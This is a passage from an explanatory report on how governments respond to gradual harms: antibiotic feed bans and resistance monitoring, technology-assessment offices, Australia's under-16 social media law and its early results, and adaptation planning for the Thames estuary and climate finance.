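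Denmark also set up DANMAP, a national programme that monitors antibiotic use and resistance. Laboratories collect bacteria from healthy animals at slaughter, from meat and from patients, and test them in the same way every year. Scientists can compare the results with how much of each drug farmers and doctors have used. The programme soon exposed a weakness in the avoparcin ban. Farmers had switched to other growth promoters, and total use kept rising until 1998, according to *Danish Integrated Antimicrobial Resistance Monitoring and Research Program*. That year the poultry and pig industries, worried about their customers, gave up growth promoters for broilers and older pigs. Use in younger pigs ended in 1999.

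The EU followed with bans on avoparcin in 1997 and on four more drugs in 1999, although its advisory committee had found no immediate danger from one of the four, virginiamycin. Pfizer, which made virginiamycin, sued, but an EU court upheld the ban in 2002. The court ruled that the EU could act without full proof of a risk, but not on a purely hypothetical risk, and that it could depart from its advisers' opinion if it gave scientific reasons. This test is looser than the one American workplace regulators failed to meet when regulating benzene.

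The United States had good evidence early that antibiotics in animal feed could spread resistant bacteria to people. In 1976 the microbiologist Stuart Levy reported an experiment, paid for by an industry association, in which he gave chickens feed containing tetracycline. Within a week nearly all their gut bacteria were resistant, and within six months resistant bacteria had become common in the people living on the farm, but not in their neighbours. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed in 1977 to withdraw its approval of penicillin and most tetracycline in feed. Manufacturers asked for hearings, but congressional committees told the agency to wait for more research, and it never held the hearings.

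The FDA had strong legal powers. Once it had raised a serious question about an animal drug, the manufacturer had to show that the drug was safe. But the agency had to repeat this process for each product. The case against one poultry antibiotic, enrofloxacin, took almost five years and cost the agency about $3.3 million before it withdrew the drug in 2005.

In 2011 the FDA dropped its 1977 proposals. Two years later it asked companies to remove growth promotion from the labels of antibiotics that are important in human medicine, and by January 2017 they had all done so. Farmers also needed a vet's approval to put these drugs in feed or water, but vets could still approve them to prevent disease. Sales of these drugs for food animals fell by a third in 2017, to 43% below their 2015 peak, then rose by 9% in 2018. The new labels can't account for all of the fall, because large chicken producers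 had already started giving up antibiotics to please their customers.

### What followed the bans

Total antibiotic use in Swedish animals fell by about 55% in the thirteen years after the ban, according to a 2001 review by the Swedish veterinarian Martin Wierup. Chicken farmers coped well. At first they gave about 90% of broilers virginiamycin to prevent disease, but from 1988 they used penicillin only during outbreaks. Production nearly doubled in twelve years (*Restrictions on antimicrobial use in food animal production*). Pig farmers had more trouble. Deaths among newly weaned piglets rose by about 1.5 percentage points, and farmers used more medicated feed for several years, until they improved housing and hygiene.

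In Denmark, total antibiotic use in animals fell by 35% between 1996 and 2003, while prescribed use doubled. The doubling, which critics of the ban cite as proof that healthy animals fell sick without medication, started from an unusually low base. Prescribed use had just dropped from about 90 tonnes in 1994 to 48 in 1996, after the government limited vets' profits, and by 2003 it was only slightly above its 1994 level.

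The best evidence that the bans worked is the fall in resistance among bacteria from farm animals. In 1995, 73% of the *Enterococcus faecium* samples from Danish broilers were resistant to vancomycin, and by 2005 fewer than 3% were. In pigs the share stayed at about 20% for years after the avoparcin ban, then fell to 6% by 2000. Frank Aarestrup and colleagues, who reported the pig results in 2001, traced the delay to tylosin, which pig farmers kept using until 1998. The genes for resistance to the two drugs were close together in the pigs' bacteria, so tylosin preserved both. That pattern is hard to explain unless the drugs were causing the resistance.

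The benefit to people is less certain. According to *Reduced Antibiotic Use in Livestock*, a Dutch study found that vancomycin-resistant enterococci also declined in healthy people within two years of the avoparcin ban. But American farmers never used avoparcin, and the same bacteria still became a serious problem in American hospitals, mainly because of how doctors used antibiotics. Banning growth promoters removes one source of resistance but does not change how antibiotics are used in medicine.

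Researchers still disagree about how much antimicrobial bans harm animal health. *Benefits and risks of antimicrobial use in food-producing animals*, a review that stresses the drawbacks of bans, reports that deaths among weaned Danish piglets rose from 2.7% to 3.5% and that gut infections rose by 600%. It also states that prescribed use grew by 33.6%, from 48 tonnes in 2001 to 125.5 tonnes in 2010. Those tonnages imply a rise of 161%, and the review's 2001 figures for three groups of drugs add up to 58 tonnes, more than the total it gives for that year.

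Schlundt and Aarestrup (2017) could not find the 600% figure in either source the review cites for it. They also object that the figures on deaths cover only the years immediately before and after the ban. Aarestrup's earlier analysis of 1992 to 2008 found that the death rate was about the same at the end as at the beginning, while the number of pigs raised per sow grew from 21 to 25. Aarestrup had helped build the Danish programme and was hardly neutral, but the longer series is the better test. Better breeding and housing contributed to these results, so they show that farms could thrive without growth promoters, but not that giving them up cost nothing.

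A review for the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that the ban cost Danish farmers about one euro per pig, or 1% of production costs, and found no net cost for poultry. Evans and Wegener (2003) found less *Salmonella* in broilers and pork after 1998, although some people had feared that more would reach consumers. They found no change in *Campylobacter*, another cause of food poisoning, in broilers. Denmark was running a separate campaign against *Salmonella* at the time, so the ban probably did not cause the fall.

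After bans on using antibiotics to promote growth, farmers in Denmark and the Netherlands used more of them as treatment. Denmark could target individual farms because its VetStat database had recorded each farm's prescriptions since 2000. In 2010 the authorities began warning pig farmers who used more than twice the average. These farmers needed a vet's plan for reducing use and could eventually face unannounced inspections at their own expense. The aim was a 10% cut by 2013. Use per pig fell by 25% between 2009 and 2011, according to the *EMA and EFSA Joint Scientific Opinion*, a review by the EU's medicines and food safety agencies.

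### International action in 2026

Drug-resistant infections directly caused an estimated 1.27 million deaths in 2019. In 2024 governments at the United Nations promised to reduce deaths from resistance by 10% by 2030, but dropped a proposed 30% cut in antimicrobial use in farming. In May 2026 the World Health Assembly adopted a new global plan on resistance for 2026–2036 (Down To Earth, *79th World Health Assembly pushes for stronger global action on antimicrobial resistance*, 2026). According to an estimate in a draft of the plan, cutting antimicrobial use in livestock by 30% within five years could add $120 billion to the world economy.

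An independent evidence panel, in some ways a counterpart of the IPCC, is behind schedule. A UN advisory group proposed it in 2019, and the 2024 declaration invited four international agencies to establish it in 2025. Their *Roadmap for Establishing an Independent Panel for Evidence for Action* (2025) scheduled the launch for December 2025. According to Global Strategy Lab's *Help shape the future of global AMR evidence and policy!* (2026), in November 2026 the agencies had written the founding documents but had not yet set up the panel, which was due "later this year".

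Under a 2025 draft analysed by Global Strategy Lab (2025), a committee of 30 independent experts would make the panel's decisions, and governments would be less directly involved than an earlier draft proposed. This should let the panel write reports faster than the IPCC does, but it may also make those reports easier to ignore.

National capacity to deal with antimicrobial resistance is very uneven. In a 2026 WHO survey of 183 countries, nearly nine in ten had a national plan against resistance, up from about four in ten in 2017. But only 36% had a reference laboratory that could test for resistance in all the bacteria and fungi that WHO monitors (Hürriyet Daily News' *WHO sounds the alarm on antimicrobial resistance threat* (2026)). Only about 10% of national plans have adequate funding, according to a draft agreement that Fletcher (2026) describes in *Governments Asked To Recommit To Fighting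 Antimicrobial Resistance At Ministerial Meeting*. Ministers are due to discuss the draft in Abuja on 6–8 December 2026.

### A standing office for technology assessment

Denmark's DANMAP programme monitors antimicrobial resistance, a hazard scientists already know about. Technology-assessment offices instead study the possible effects of new technologies, so that legislators don't have to rely on ministries and lobbyists for that information. The US Congress created the best-known one, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1972.

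Committees of the US Congress requested studies from the Office of Technology Assessment, and a board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, decided which ones to approve. For each study, the staff assembled an advisory panel that typically included companies, academics and campaigners, then sent drafts to outside reviewers. The final report set out several policies and their likely effects but did not recommend one. A study usually took one to two years. The office had produced about 750 reports by the time it closed in 1995, when it was spending about $22 million a year.

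Republicans won control of Congress in 1994 after promising to shrink the government, and they began with Congress's own staff. Critics of the Office of Technology Assessment said its reports duplicated work done elsewhere and often came too late for the votes they were meant to inform. Some also suspected it of favouring Democrats, citing its sceptical studies of President Reagan's missile defence plan. Congress stopped funding the office but never repealed the law that created it.

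People still disagree about whether closing the Office of Technology Assessment mattered. Supporters credit its review of a plan to buy computers for the Social Security Administration with saving $368 million, enough to fund the office for about 17 years. Sceptics reply that Congress can get advice from the National Academies, the Congressional Research Service or the Government Accountability Office, which set up a dedicated technology team in 2019. That year the National Academy of Public Administration advised Congress to strengthen these bodies instead of reviving the office.

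The history of antibiotics in animal feed suggests that an advisory body like Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) has limited influence. The OTA published *Drugs in Livestock Feed* in 1979, two years after the FDA proposed restricting antibiotics in feed, and a study of antibiotic-resistant bacteria in 1995, the month it closed. Neither report led Congress to restrict growth promoters. The OTA's closure probably mattered less for hazards like this one, which already had a regulator and a research literature, than for new technologies that no agency was responsible for.

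### Capacity or political will

Governments may build institutional capacity because they are already determined to act. If so, Denmark monitors antibiotic resistance well because its government cared about the problem, and the monitoring does not separately explain the government's response.

The dates of the bans largely support this objection. Sweden imposed its ban nine years before DANMAP existed, and did not start its own national programme for monitoring resistance in animals until 2000. Its farmers' demand for a ban was enough for it to act without such a programme. The FDA had scientists, evidence and legal powers in 1977, but Congress did not want it to use them.

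The objection fits events after the bans less well. The EU's 2006 ban applied to every member on the same day, yet antibiotic use for treatment remained high in some countries, including the Netherlands. The Dutch later required farms to register their use, compared farms with one another and set national targets, and sales halved between 2009 and 2012. The ban alone had not achieved this reduction because officials could not tell which farms were using the most. The Dutch government had also become more determined by then, after doctors found resistant staphylococci spreading from pigs to farmers. The comparison therefore suggests that determination needed data to be effective, but it can't show what effect the data would have had without that determination.

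Capacity can also create political will. Danish ministers banned avoparcin after their own laboratories found resistant bacteria on Danish farms, evidence that was harder to dismiss than a British report from 1969. There are too few countries, and they differ in too many ways, to measure how much each factor contributed.

A government's will to act can change faster than its capacity to act. Within weeks, a scandal or an election can make a government determined to act, but it still needs ten years to collect a ten-year record of antibiotic resistance. When Congress required companies to report their sales of farm antibiotics, it could not recover reliable figures for the three decades since the FDA's first proposals.

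## Public pressure and the timing of action

In November 2024 Australia's parliament passed a law to keep children under 16 off social media, eight days after the government introduced it. Researchers at the time still disagreed about whether social media was damaging teenagers' mental health. By contrast, governments had taken decades to act on leaded petrol and farm antibiotics. Australia moved quickly because parents, newspapers and both main parties supported the law, and gradual harms seldom attract that kind of support.

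### Why gradual harm gets little attention

Gradual harm gives reporters no single event to cover, and its victims are scattered or not yet born. Most benefits of prevention also arrive several elections after the costs.

In a 2009 study of American counties, the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparation prevented about $15 of later damage.

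John Kingdon gave the best-known account of how a neglected problem reaches the top of the agenda in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He based it on 247 interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy. Kingdon described three "streams" that run largely independently:

- **Problems** gain attention through statistics, dramatic events or complaints about existing programmes.
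- **Proposals** develop slowly among specialists, who drop ideas that look unworkable, unaffordable or unacceptable to the public.
- **Politics** changes with elections, campaigns and the national mood.

A government usually acts when a recognized problem, a proposed solution and favorable politics come together, which Kingdon called a policy window. Windows close quickly, so officials tend to adopt a proposal that is already available, even if it fits the problem badly. His theory is hard to test, because a researcher can always find a window after a law has passed.

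Thomas Birkland studied dramatic events more systematically in *After Disaster* (1997). He defined a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, causes harm or suggests greater harm to come, and becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time. He then measured how news coverage and testimony to Congress changed after earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents.

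Birkland found that the attention a disaster received depended on both the damage and who was ready to use the event to press for better policy. An organised community of scientists and engineers did this for earthquakes, but hardly any such group existed for hurricanes. After the *Exxon Valdez* spilled 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska in 1989, Congress passed a law on oil spills within 17 months, ending more than a decade of deadlock. Birkland mainly measured attention, which doesn't show whether the resulting laws were good.

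A discovery such as the ozone hole can serve as a focusing event, drawing public attention to a gradual harm, and some researchers expect AI incidents to do the same. In the case of social media, a best-selling book and the stories of bereaved parents drew much of the attention.

### What researchers knew about social media and teenagers

Adolescent mental health clearly worsened on most measures. In the United States, the share of high-school girls who reported persistent sadness or hopelessness rose from 36% in 2011 to 57% in 2021, then fell to 53% in 2023. In Australia, 26% of people aged 16 to 24 had a mental disorder in 2007, compared with 39% in 2020–2022. Social media spread over the same period, but people also became more open about mental illness, and the later figures include pandemic years.

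The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media were a major cause of the rise in teenage mental illness. He proposed phone-free schools, more unsupervised play and a minimum age of 16 for social media. His critics include Candice Odgers, who studies adolescent development, and the Oxford psychologist Andrew Przybylski. In a review of the book for *Nature*, Odgers wrote that hundreds of researchers had looked for large effects and found no effects, small effects or mixed results. She added that teenagers who are already troubled may use social media more.

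The two sides disagree partly about which correlation matters. In 2019 Amy Orben and Przybylski analysed surveys of about 355,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their wellbeing. Haidt objects that this figure combines boys with girls, and television with Instagram. He puts the correlation between social media use and poor mental health among girls at 0.15 to 0.20, which would correspond to 2–4% of the variation.

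Australian studies had similar results. For *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* (2026), Bilston, Brown and colleagues surveyed 365 adolescents just before the ban. Having ever used social media explained 3.4% of the variation in anxiety and 1.4% of the variation in depression. Children who had started younger also had more symptoms. But a single survey can't show whether social media made children anxious or anxious children were drawn to it. Another study, reported in AdNews' *No access to social media might be as harmful as excessive use* (2026), linked moderate use to better wellbeing than heavy use or none.

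Experiments can test cause and effect, but few have involved children. In one of the largest, published in 2025, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid American adults to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before an election. Their emotional state improved by 0.06 standard deviations without Facebook and 0.04 without Instagram. Christopher Ferguson's 2024 review of 27 experiments found an average benefit of 0.09, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. A two-week Danish trial with 181 children found a much larger benefit, 0.53, but it restricted nearly all recreational screen time, and the parents who rated the children knew which group they were in.

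Haidt replies that these experiments miss harm to whole groups. A girl who leaves Instagram alone may feel lonely because her friends are still there, but she might be better off if they all left together. In the best test of this idea, Luca Braghieri and colleagues studied Facebook's staggered arrival at American colleges between 2004 and 2006 and found that access to the site worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. Today's apps may do more harm than early Facebook did, and younger teenagers may be more vulnerable.

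If social media lowered young Australians' mental health by an average of 0.1 standard deviations, the share with a disorder would rise from 26% to about 29%, assuming mental health follows a bell curve. The reported rise to 39% would require a decline of about 0.36 standard deviations. Social media could therefore be harming many young people while other causes, or changes in reporting, account for most of the rise.

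Official reviewers reached different conclusions because they asked different questions. In 2023, a committee of the US National Academies found that research did not support the claim that social media changes adolescent health across the population. Earlier that year, the US Surgeon General had concluded that there was not enough evidence to call social media sufficiently safe for children. Both statements can be true, and which one should guide policy depends on who has the burden of proof, as it did in Kehoe and Touart's dispute over leaded petrol.

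### The route to Australia's law

Kingdon's theory fits the Australian case well. The statistics on mental health had made the problem familiar, and an age limit was simple to explain. Peter Malinauskas, the premier of South Australia, said his wife had read Haidt's book and told him to do something about it. In May 2024 he asked Robert French, a former chief justice of the High Court, to work out how a state ban could operate.

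News Corp's Australian papers launched a campaign that month, and another group began a petition that attracted more than 100,000 signatures. Parents whose children had died after online bullying or blackmail publicly called for an age limit. In June the opposition leader, Peter Dutton, promised a ban for under-16s within 100 days of taking office. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, who faced an election by May 2025, announced in September that he would legislate for a minimum age.

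More than 140 academics and other experts signed an open letter calling a ban too blunt an instrument. A parliamentary committee on social media did not recommend one in its final report. When the government introduced its bill in November, the Senate gave the public about a day to comment and received some 15,000 submissions. In a YouGov poll that month, 77% of respondents supported the ban.

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required social media platforms to take "reasonable steps" to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. Platforms can be fined up to A$49.5 million. Neither children nor their parents face penalties, according to the Department of Infrastructure's *Social media minimum age*. The online safety regulator, eSafety, identified ten platforms that it thought the law covered, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube.

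### What happened after the ban

Platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025 and blocked more than 300,000 others by March, according to eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026). Meta alone removed 1,536,000 accounts in the first year, as The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026) reported.

Those numbers are a poor guide to how many children left, because one child may have several accounts and some accounts were inactive. Education Next's *New Australian Law Restricts Social Media for Kids. Is It Working?* cites an estimate by Haidt and two colleagues that the 4.7 million accounts belonged to 2.5 million children. But Australia has only about 2.6 million children aged 8 to 15, and half of the parents eSafety surveyed said their child had had an account, so the number of children with accounts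 was probably closer to 1.3 million.

eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) followed 803 children aged 10 to 15 from just before the ban until March and April 2026.

| Measure | Before | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Thought most children their age used social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
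| Parents unaware that their child had used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |

Most children who kept their accounts did not need a sophisticated workaround. Half said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18% said it had guessed their age wrongly. About 37% had listed their age as 16 or over, while fewer used a virtual private network to hide their location.

Two independent studies also found widespread use. *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026) followed 408 adolescents and found that more than 85% of those under 16 still used restricted platforms. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among those aged 14 and 15, and rose from 80% to 89% among those over 16. But the researchers found no clear difference between adolescents just below the age limit and those just above it. They had designed that comparison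 to detect a gap of 45 percentage points, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bans Fail*, surveyed 507 teenagers and estimated that only 27% of those aged 14 and 15 complied with the ban. On average, teenagers said they would comply only if about three-quarters of their peers did, and they saw those who complied as less popular. The researchers concluded that compliance was more likely to fall than to rise unless enforcement changed. That conclusion relies on answers to hypothetical questions, and teenagers' willingness would matter much less if platforms checked ages properly.

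eSafety found no change in children's sleep, self-esteem, distress or general wellbeing. About 65% of the children said the ban had not affected them, 20% reported negative effects and 12% positive ones. Some found it harder to keep in touch with friends, while others felt less pressure to be online.

The lack of change in wellbeing doesn't show that social media is harmless, because account ownership fell by only ten percentage points. If losing an account improved a child's wellbeing by 0.1 standard deviations, the average across all children would rise by only 0.01 standard deviations, far too little for a survey of 803 children to detect.

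The government blames the companies. It has raised the maximum fine to A$109.2 million and given eSafety more power to demand documents. In October 2026 the communications minister, Anika Wells, said she expected legal action against Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube (The Straits Times' *Australia to sue Facebook, TikTok for alleged breaches of ban*).

Opponents have also gone to court. In November the High Court heard challenges from Reddit and the Digital Freedom Project, a rights group. Both argue that the law restricts political communication, which Australia's constitution implicitly protects (McGuirk, 2026, *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*). Reddit also argues that it does not belong in the same category as the other platforms.

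### The countries that followed

Other governments did not wait for these results. By the end of October 2026, more than 20 countries had taken up legislation on young people's use of social media, according to an AFP count reported in Segye Ilbo's *호주서 시작된 청소년 SNS 규제… 세계 각국으로 확산*. The table lists some of the main examples.

| Place | Rule | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | No new accounts under 16 on major platforms | In force since March 2026 |
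| Malaysia | No social media under 16 | In force |
| Brazil | Accounts of under-16s linked to a parent's or guardian's | In force since March 2026 |
| Turkey | No new accounts under 15 | In force since November 2026 |
| Greece | No social media under 15 | Passed; starts January 2027 |
| Andorra | Minimum age of 16 on selected networks | Passed in November 2026 |
| Britain | No social media under 16 | Announced in June 2026; planned for 2027 |
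| European Union | No accounts under 13; limited, supervised use at 13–14 | Proposed in September 2026 |

Brazil relies more on parents and platform duties than on excluding children, as Adevărul's *Italia pregătește interzicerea rețelelor sociale pentru copiii sub 13 ani* points out. In August, France's Constitutional Council struck down a social media ban for under-15s, according to LB.ua's *Італія планує обмежити доступ підлітків до соцмереж* (2026). The council found that the ban restricted free expression unnecessarily and disproportionately, and the government is revising it.

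*The World's Growing Patchwork of Age Bans and What It Reveals* (Perrino, 2026) finds that governments generally prefer rules requiring safer design over complete bans, a broader trend that headlines about bans can hide.

### Acting early or aiming better

Supporters of the ban argue that waiting for proof would expose another generation. Users in Bilston and colleagues' survey had started at an average age of 11, and about 300,000 Australian children reach that age each year. About three million more would therefore be exposed before a study that followed children for ten years produced results. Parliament could also repeal an age limit more easily than it could undo any harm to those children.

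This is a good argument for acting early, but not necessarily for a ban. If the alarm is false, a ban would make children lose friendships, information and a place to speak, and those losses may be greatest for teenagers who are isolated where they live. The argument also holds only if the ban reduces exposure, which it had barely done after three months.

Critics fear that a ban displaces better measures. Odgers warned that blaming social media could distract people from other causes of mental illness, and many researchers would rather regulate features such as endless scrolling and recommendations. A ban on accounts also does not prevent much of the exposure. Before the law took effect, 86% of the children in eSafety's survey had recently used a restricted platform, but only 52% had their own account on one. Children who watch without an account, or pretend to be adults, may also lose the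 protections that platforms give teenagers. The number of parents who did not know about their child's use rose, which is another cause for concern.

The timing of Australia's laws somewhat supports this objection. In November 2024 the government also announced plans for a "digital duty of care", which would require platforms to prevent foreseeable harm to users of any age. Parliament passed the ban that month, but eSafety was still preparing for the duty of care in August 2026, according to MLex (2026). The duty is more complicated to draft, so the ban may not have caused the delay. Australia also changed its definition of a restricted platform in March 2026 to focus on addictive or harmful features, and the EU's proposal combines age limits with design rules.

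Public pressure led Australia to act without a scientific consensus, but also to choose a ban that voters could easily understand over a measure that matched the suspected causes. The ban could still help settle the scientific dispute. eSafety plans further surveys until late 2027, and a review of the law must begin within two years of its start. If platforms enforce the age limit by then, researchers can study what happens when whole groups of friends leave together, which experiments on individual volunteers cannot show.

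## How adaptation works and where it fails

Adaptation can take as long as prevention. In 1953 a storm surge in the North Sea killed 307 people in England and flooded towns along the Thames estuary. The government eventually chose to protect London with a movable barrier across the river, which began operating in 1982. Britain took 29 years to adapt to a danger that was already evident. With gradual harm, planners have to start before the damage appears, when they don't yet know how large it will be.

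### Why governments adapt

Some governments choose to adapt because they expect it to cost less than prevention. *Climate Change Policy* (1993), a white paper by the National Academy of Sciences and two sister academies, judged that Americans "could probably adapt" to the likely warming. But it also recommended cutting emissions as insurance against surprises, because adaptation could be expensive, poorer countries would find it harder, and the United States could cut its emissions by 10 to 40% at very low cost.

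Governments also adapt by default, after prevention has stalled. Suppose ten equal countries can each spend $10 billion on either prevention or adaptation. Prevention by one country reduces the damage by $3 billion in all ten, while adaptation reduces it by $15 billion, but only at home. A country deciding alone will adapt. If all ten do so, each gains $5 billion after costs, but each would have gained $20 billion if all had chosen prevention. *Climate Change in a Public Goods Game* (2010), an experiment in which players faced a similar choice, found that those facing a larger disaster did not invest significantly more in prevention.

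Adaptation is necessary when past use of a technology has already made some harm unavoidable. If carbon dioxide emissions stopped today, global temperature would probably level off fairly soon, but the sea would keep rising for centuries as the deep ocean warmed and ice sheets melted. Coastal cities must prepare for that rise whatever happens to emissions. But officials can easily treat damage that governments could still prevent as if it were inevitable.

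Governments that wait for damage know where to build and can count on public support, as Britain could after the 1953 flood. But they have already suffered the first losses, and they remain exposed during construction. Governments that adapt in advance avoid both problems but may build the wrong thing. They also get little credit, since voters reward relief more than preparation.

### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

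The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published a plan in 2012 to protect London and the Thames estuary until 2100. According to its *Taking an adaptive approach*, the plan benefits 1.42 million people and homes worth £321 billion.

The planners expected the sea to rise by about 90 centimetres by 2100, but also considered increases of up to 2.7 metres in extreme water levels. Later projections were still uncertain. The University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021) reported that the rise could reach 1.15 metres under the higher scenario in Britain's 2018 climate projections.

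The Environment Agency mapped out alternative sequences of works, known as adaptation pathways, for different amounts and speeds of sea-level rise, rather than building for a single forecast. Preparing for a rise of 2.7 metres would waste a great deal of money if the sea rose by 90 centimetres, and the opposite mistake could flood London. All the pathways begin with maintaining and raising the existing defences. They then diverge, with options ranging from improving the Thames Barrier to building a new one further downstream.

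Until 2035 the Environment Agency is mainly maintaining defences, monitoring the estuary and reserving land that later works may need, according to its *Thames Estuary Asset Management Team 2100 programme*. Reserving land costs much less than building a barrier and keeps later choices open. It resembles the earlier worked example's policy of preparing now and adapting later.

The agency tracks ten indicators, including sea level, river flows, the condition of the defences, and the number of people and properties on the floodplain. It has set thresholds for some of them and must finish the relevant works before conditions reach those thresholds. *APSP Fact sheet 4 Options Thresholds* (2021) gives one threshold as an average of 50 barrier closures a year. Others concern the water level that has a 0.1% chance of occurring in any year. At the barrier, for example, that level must stay below 6.5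 metres above the national reference point for sea level.

The limit on closures gives engineers time to maintain the barrier. Closing it too often makes it less reliable, worsens water quality upstream and disrupts shipping, according to the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*. The barrier closed 50 times in the winter of 2013–14, but 41 of those closures were to make room for floodwater coming down the river. The limit is an average over several years, so that winter did not breach it.

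### Setting a trigger

A threshold is the point at which the old defence is no longer good enough. The trigger is the earlier point at which planners must decide on its replacement. If the sea rises at a rate *r* and the replacement takes *L* years, planners need a margin of *rL* between trigger and threshold. For a barrier that takes 20 years to build, with the sea rising 8 millimetres a year, the margin is 16 centimetres.

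Suppose the old defence will fail when the sea is 40 centimetres higher than today, and a new one takes 20 years to build. If the sea rises 8 millimetres a year, it will rise 16 centimetres during construction, so the planners should decide when it has risen by 24 centimetres, which would take 30 years. At 4 millimetres a year, that rise would take 60 years, and they could safely wait longer than that. They need a forecast only for the 20 years of construction, so they don't have to settle how high the sea will be in 2100.

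That shorter forecast can still be wrong. If sea level rise speeds up to 12 millimetres a year just after the decision, the 16-centimetre margin will be gone in about 13 years, and the new barrier will be nearly seven years late. A margin of 24 centimetres would prevent this, but if the sea then kept rising at 8 millimetres a year, the planners would have committed the money ten years too early.

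Delay in measurement takes up some of the margin too. Sea level varies from year to year with the weather, so planners have to average it over several years. A ten-year average shows roughly where the sea was five years ago. At 8 millimetres a year, it understates the present level by 4 centimetres, so planners should act when the average appears to leave 20 centimetres rather than 16.

### What the latest review changed

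The Environment Agency completed its first full review of the Thames Estuary 2100 plan in 2023. Its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists two earlier deadlines.

| Step | Original deadline | Revised deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Choose how to upgrade or replace the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
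| Complete the upgrade or replacement | 2070 | 2070 |

*Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) reports that sea level had risen about as fast as the original plan anticipated, so the agency saw no reason to change the 2070 date. But the agency expected to close the barrier more often as the sea rose, and higher walls upstream would let it leave the barrier open during more high tides. The review therefore brought forward raising the walls by 15 years, which it might not have done if the agency had watched only sea level.

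The earlier decision leaves 30 years instead of 20 to design, fund and build the chosen option, but even that may not be enough. A specialist quoted in *Before the flood* was fairly confident that the barrier could last until 2050 or 2060, provided the agency raised London's defences, forecast tides better and stopped closing the barrier for river floods. If the replacement has to be ready by 2060 and takes 30 years, the decision has to be made by 2030, when the agency plans its next review.

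The agency has kept all seven options in the Thames plan open for now, but the plan can't force a future government to pay for any of them, or even to keep measuring. The plan has to last for nearly ninety years, and Britain dissolved the committee meant to oversee antibiotics less than ten years after setting it up.

### The limits of adaptation

Some harms reach a point where no adaptation measure works. The IPCC calls this a hard limit. At a soft limit, a remedy exists but people can't yet afford or obtain it. Tropical coral reefs are close to a hard limit. The IPCC expects more than 99% of them to disappear at 2°C of warming, and nobody knows how to protect reefs on that scale. The American academies warned in 1993 that ecosystems would be much less able to adapt than people.

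Adaptation can also create risks elsewhere. A sea wall may deprive the next beach of sand, and air conditioners release heat into the street. Flood defences can also raise expected losses by encouraging people to build behind them. Suppose a new wall cuts the yearly chance of a flood from 1% to 0.5%, but the value of the property behind it rises from £10 billion to £30 billion. If a flood would destroy all of it, the expected loss rises from £100 million a year to £150 million. This is a concern on the Thames. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) notes that the government regards the outer estuary as a prime area for growth.

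People also have to know what they are adapting to. The Thames planners can measure the sea level with a gauge, and they know that higher water means more flooding. Nobody could have prepared for an ozone hole in this way before 1974. Even when a hazard is known, its effects can take too long to appear to serve as a trigger for action. Mesothelioma appears about forty years after exposure to asbestos, so a trigger based on deaths would have come decades too late. A timely trigger would have had to be based on the amount of dust in the air or the number of people breathing it.

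A remedy may also stop working if the cause continues. Hospitals adapted to drug-resistant staphylococci by using vancomycin, while European farmers were feeding their animals a related drug that bred resistance to vancomycin. A new antibiotic won't help patients for long if farmers and doctors use it carelessly too.

### Who can pay

The UN Environment Programme estimated in November 2026 that by 2035 the yearly cost of adapting to climate change in developing countries will reach about $305 billion. Rich countries provided between $28.2 billion and $31.7 billion in public funding in 2024, about $1 billion more than the year before, according to Global Issues' *The world is not ready* (2026).

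At the 2025 climate conference in Brazil, governments called for this funding to triple by 2035, to between $85 billion and $120 billion a year. Inflation would raise the need from $305 billion to $420 billion by then, according to Mail & Guardian's *Climate adaptation funding falling far short of what countries need* (2026), so the tripled funding would cover only 20 to 29% of the need. Developing countries' own budgets would provide another $69 billion, leaving more than half of the need uncovered.

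These estimates are rough. A year earlier, UNEP's *Adaptation Gap Report 2025* (2025) estimated the need at $310 billion using models and $365 billion using countries' own plans. The shortfall is still far larger than the differences between these estimates. The 2026 estimate also leaves out most of what private companies and households will need, which could add $260 billion a year, according to Down To Earth's *$305 billion needed, $28 billion delivered* (2026).

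The burden of adaptation is heaviest for low-income countries, which may have to spend around 4% of their national income on it. More than half of international funding for adaptation comes as loans, which add to the debts of countries that did little to cause global warming.

Funding labeled as adaptation doesn't always pay for much adaptation. UNEP examined 111 investments by 13 funds and found a strong adaptation rationale in only 15. Resilience was a secondary benefit in another 75, and the remaining 21 had no direct connection to it.

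A separate international fund is meant to help with losses that adaptation can't prevent. In its first round, 119 developing countries asked for $2.8 billion, but the fund had $342 million to give.

Rich countries have less reason to pay for adaptation abroad than for prevention abroad. Cutting carbon dioxide emissions in India also protects Britain, but a sea wall in Bangladesh protects only Bangladesh. A policy of adapting instead of preventing therefore tends to leave poor countries with harm that richer countries caused, unless someone compensates them.

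### Does planning to adapt weaken prevention?

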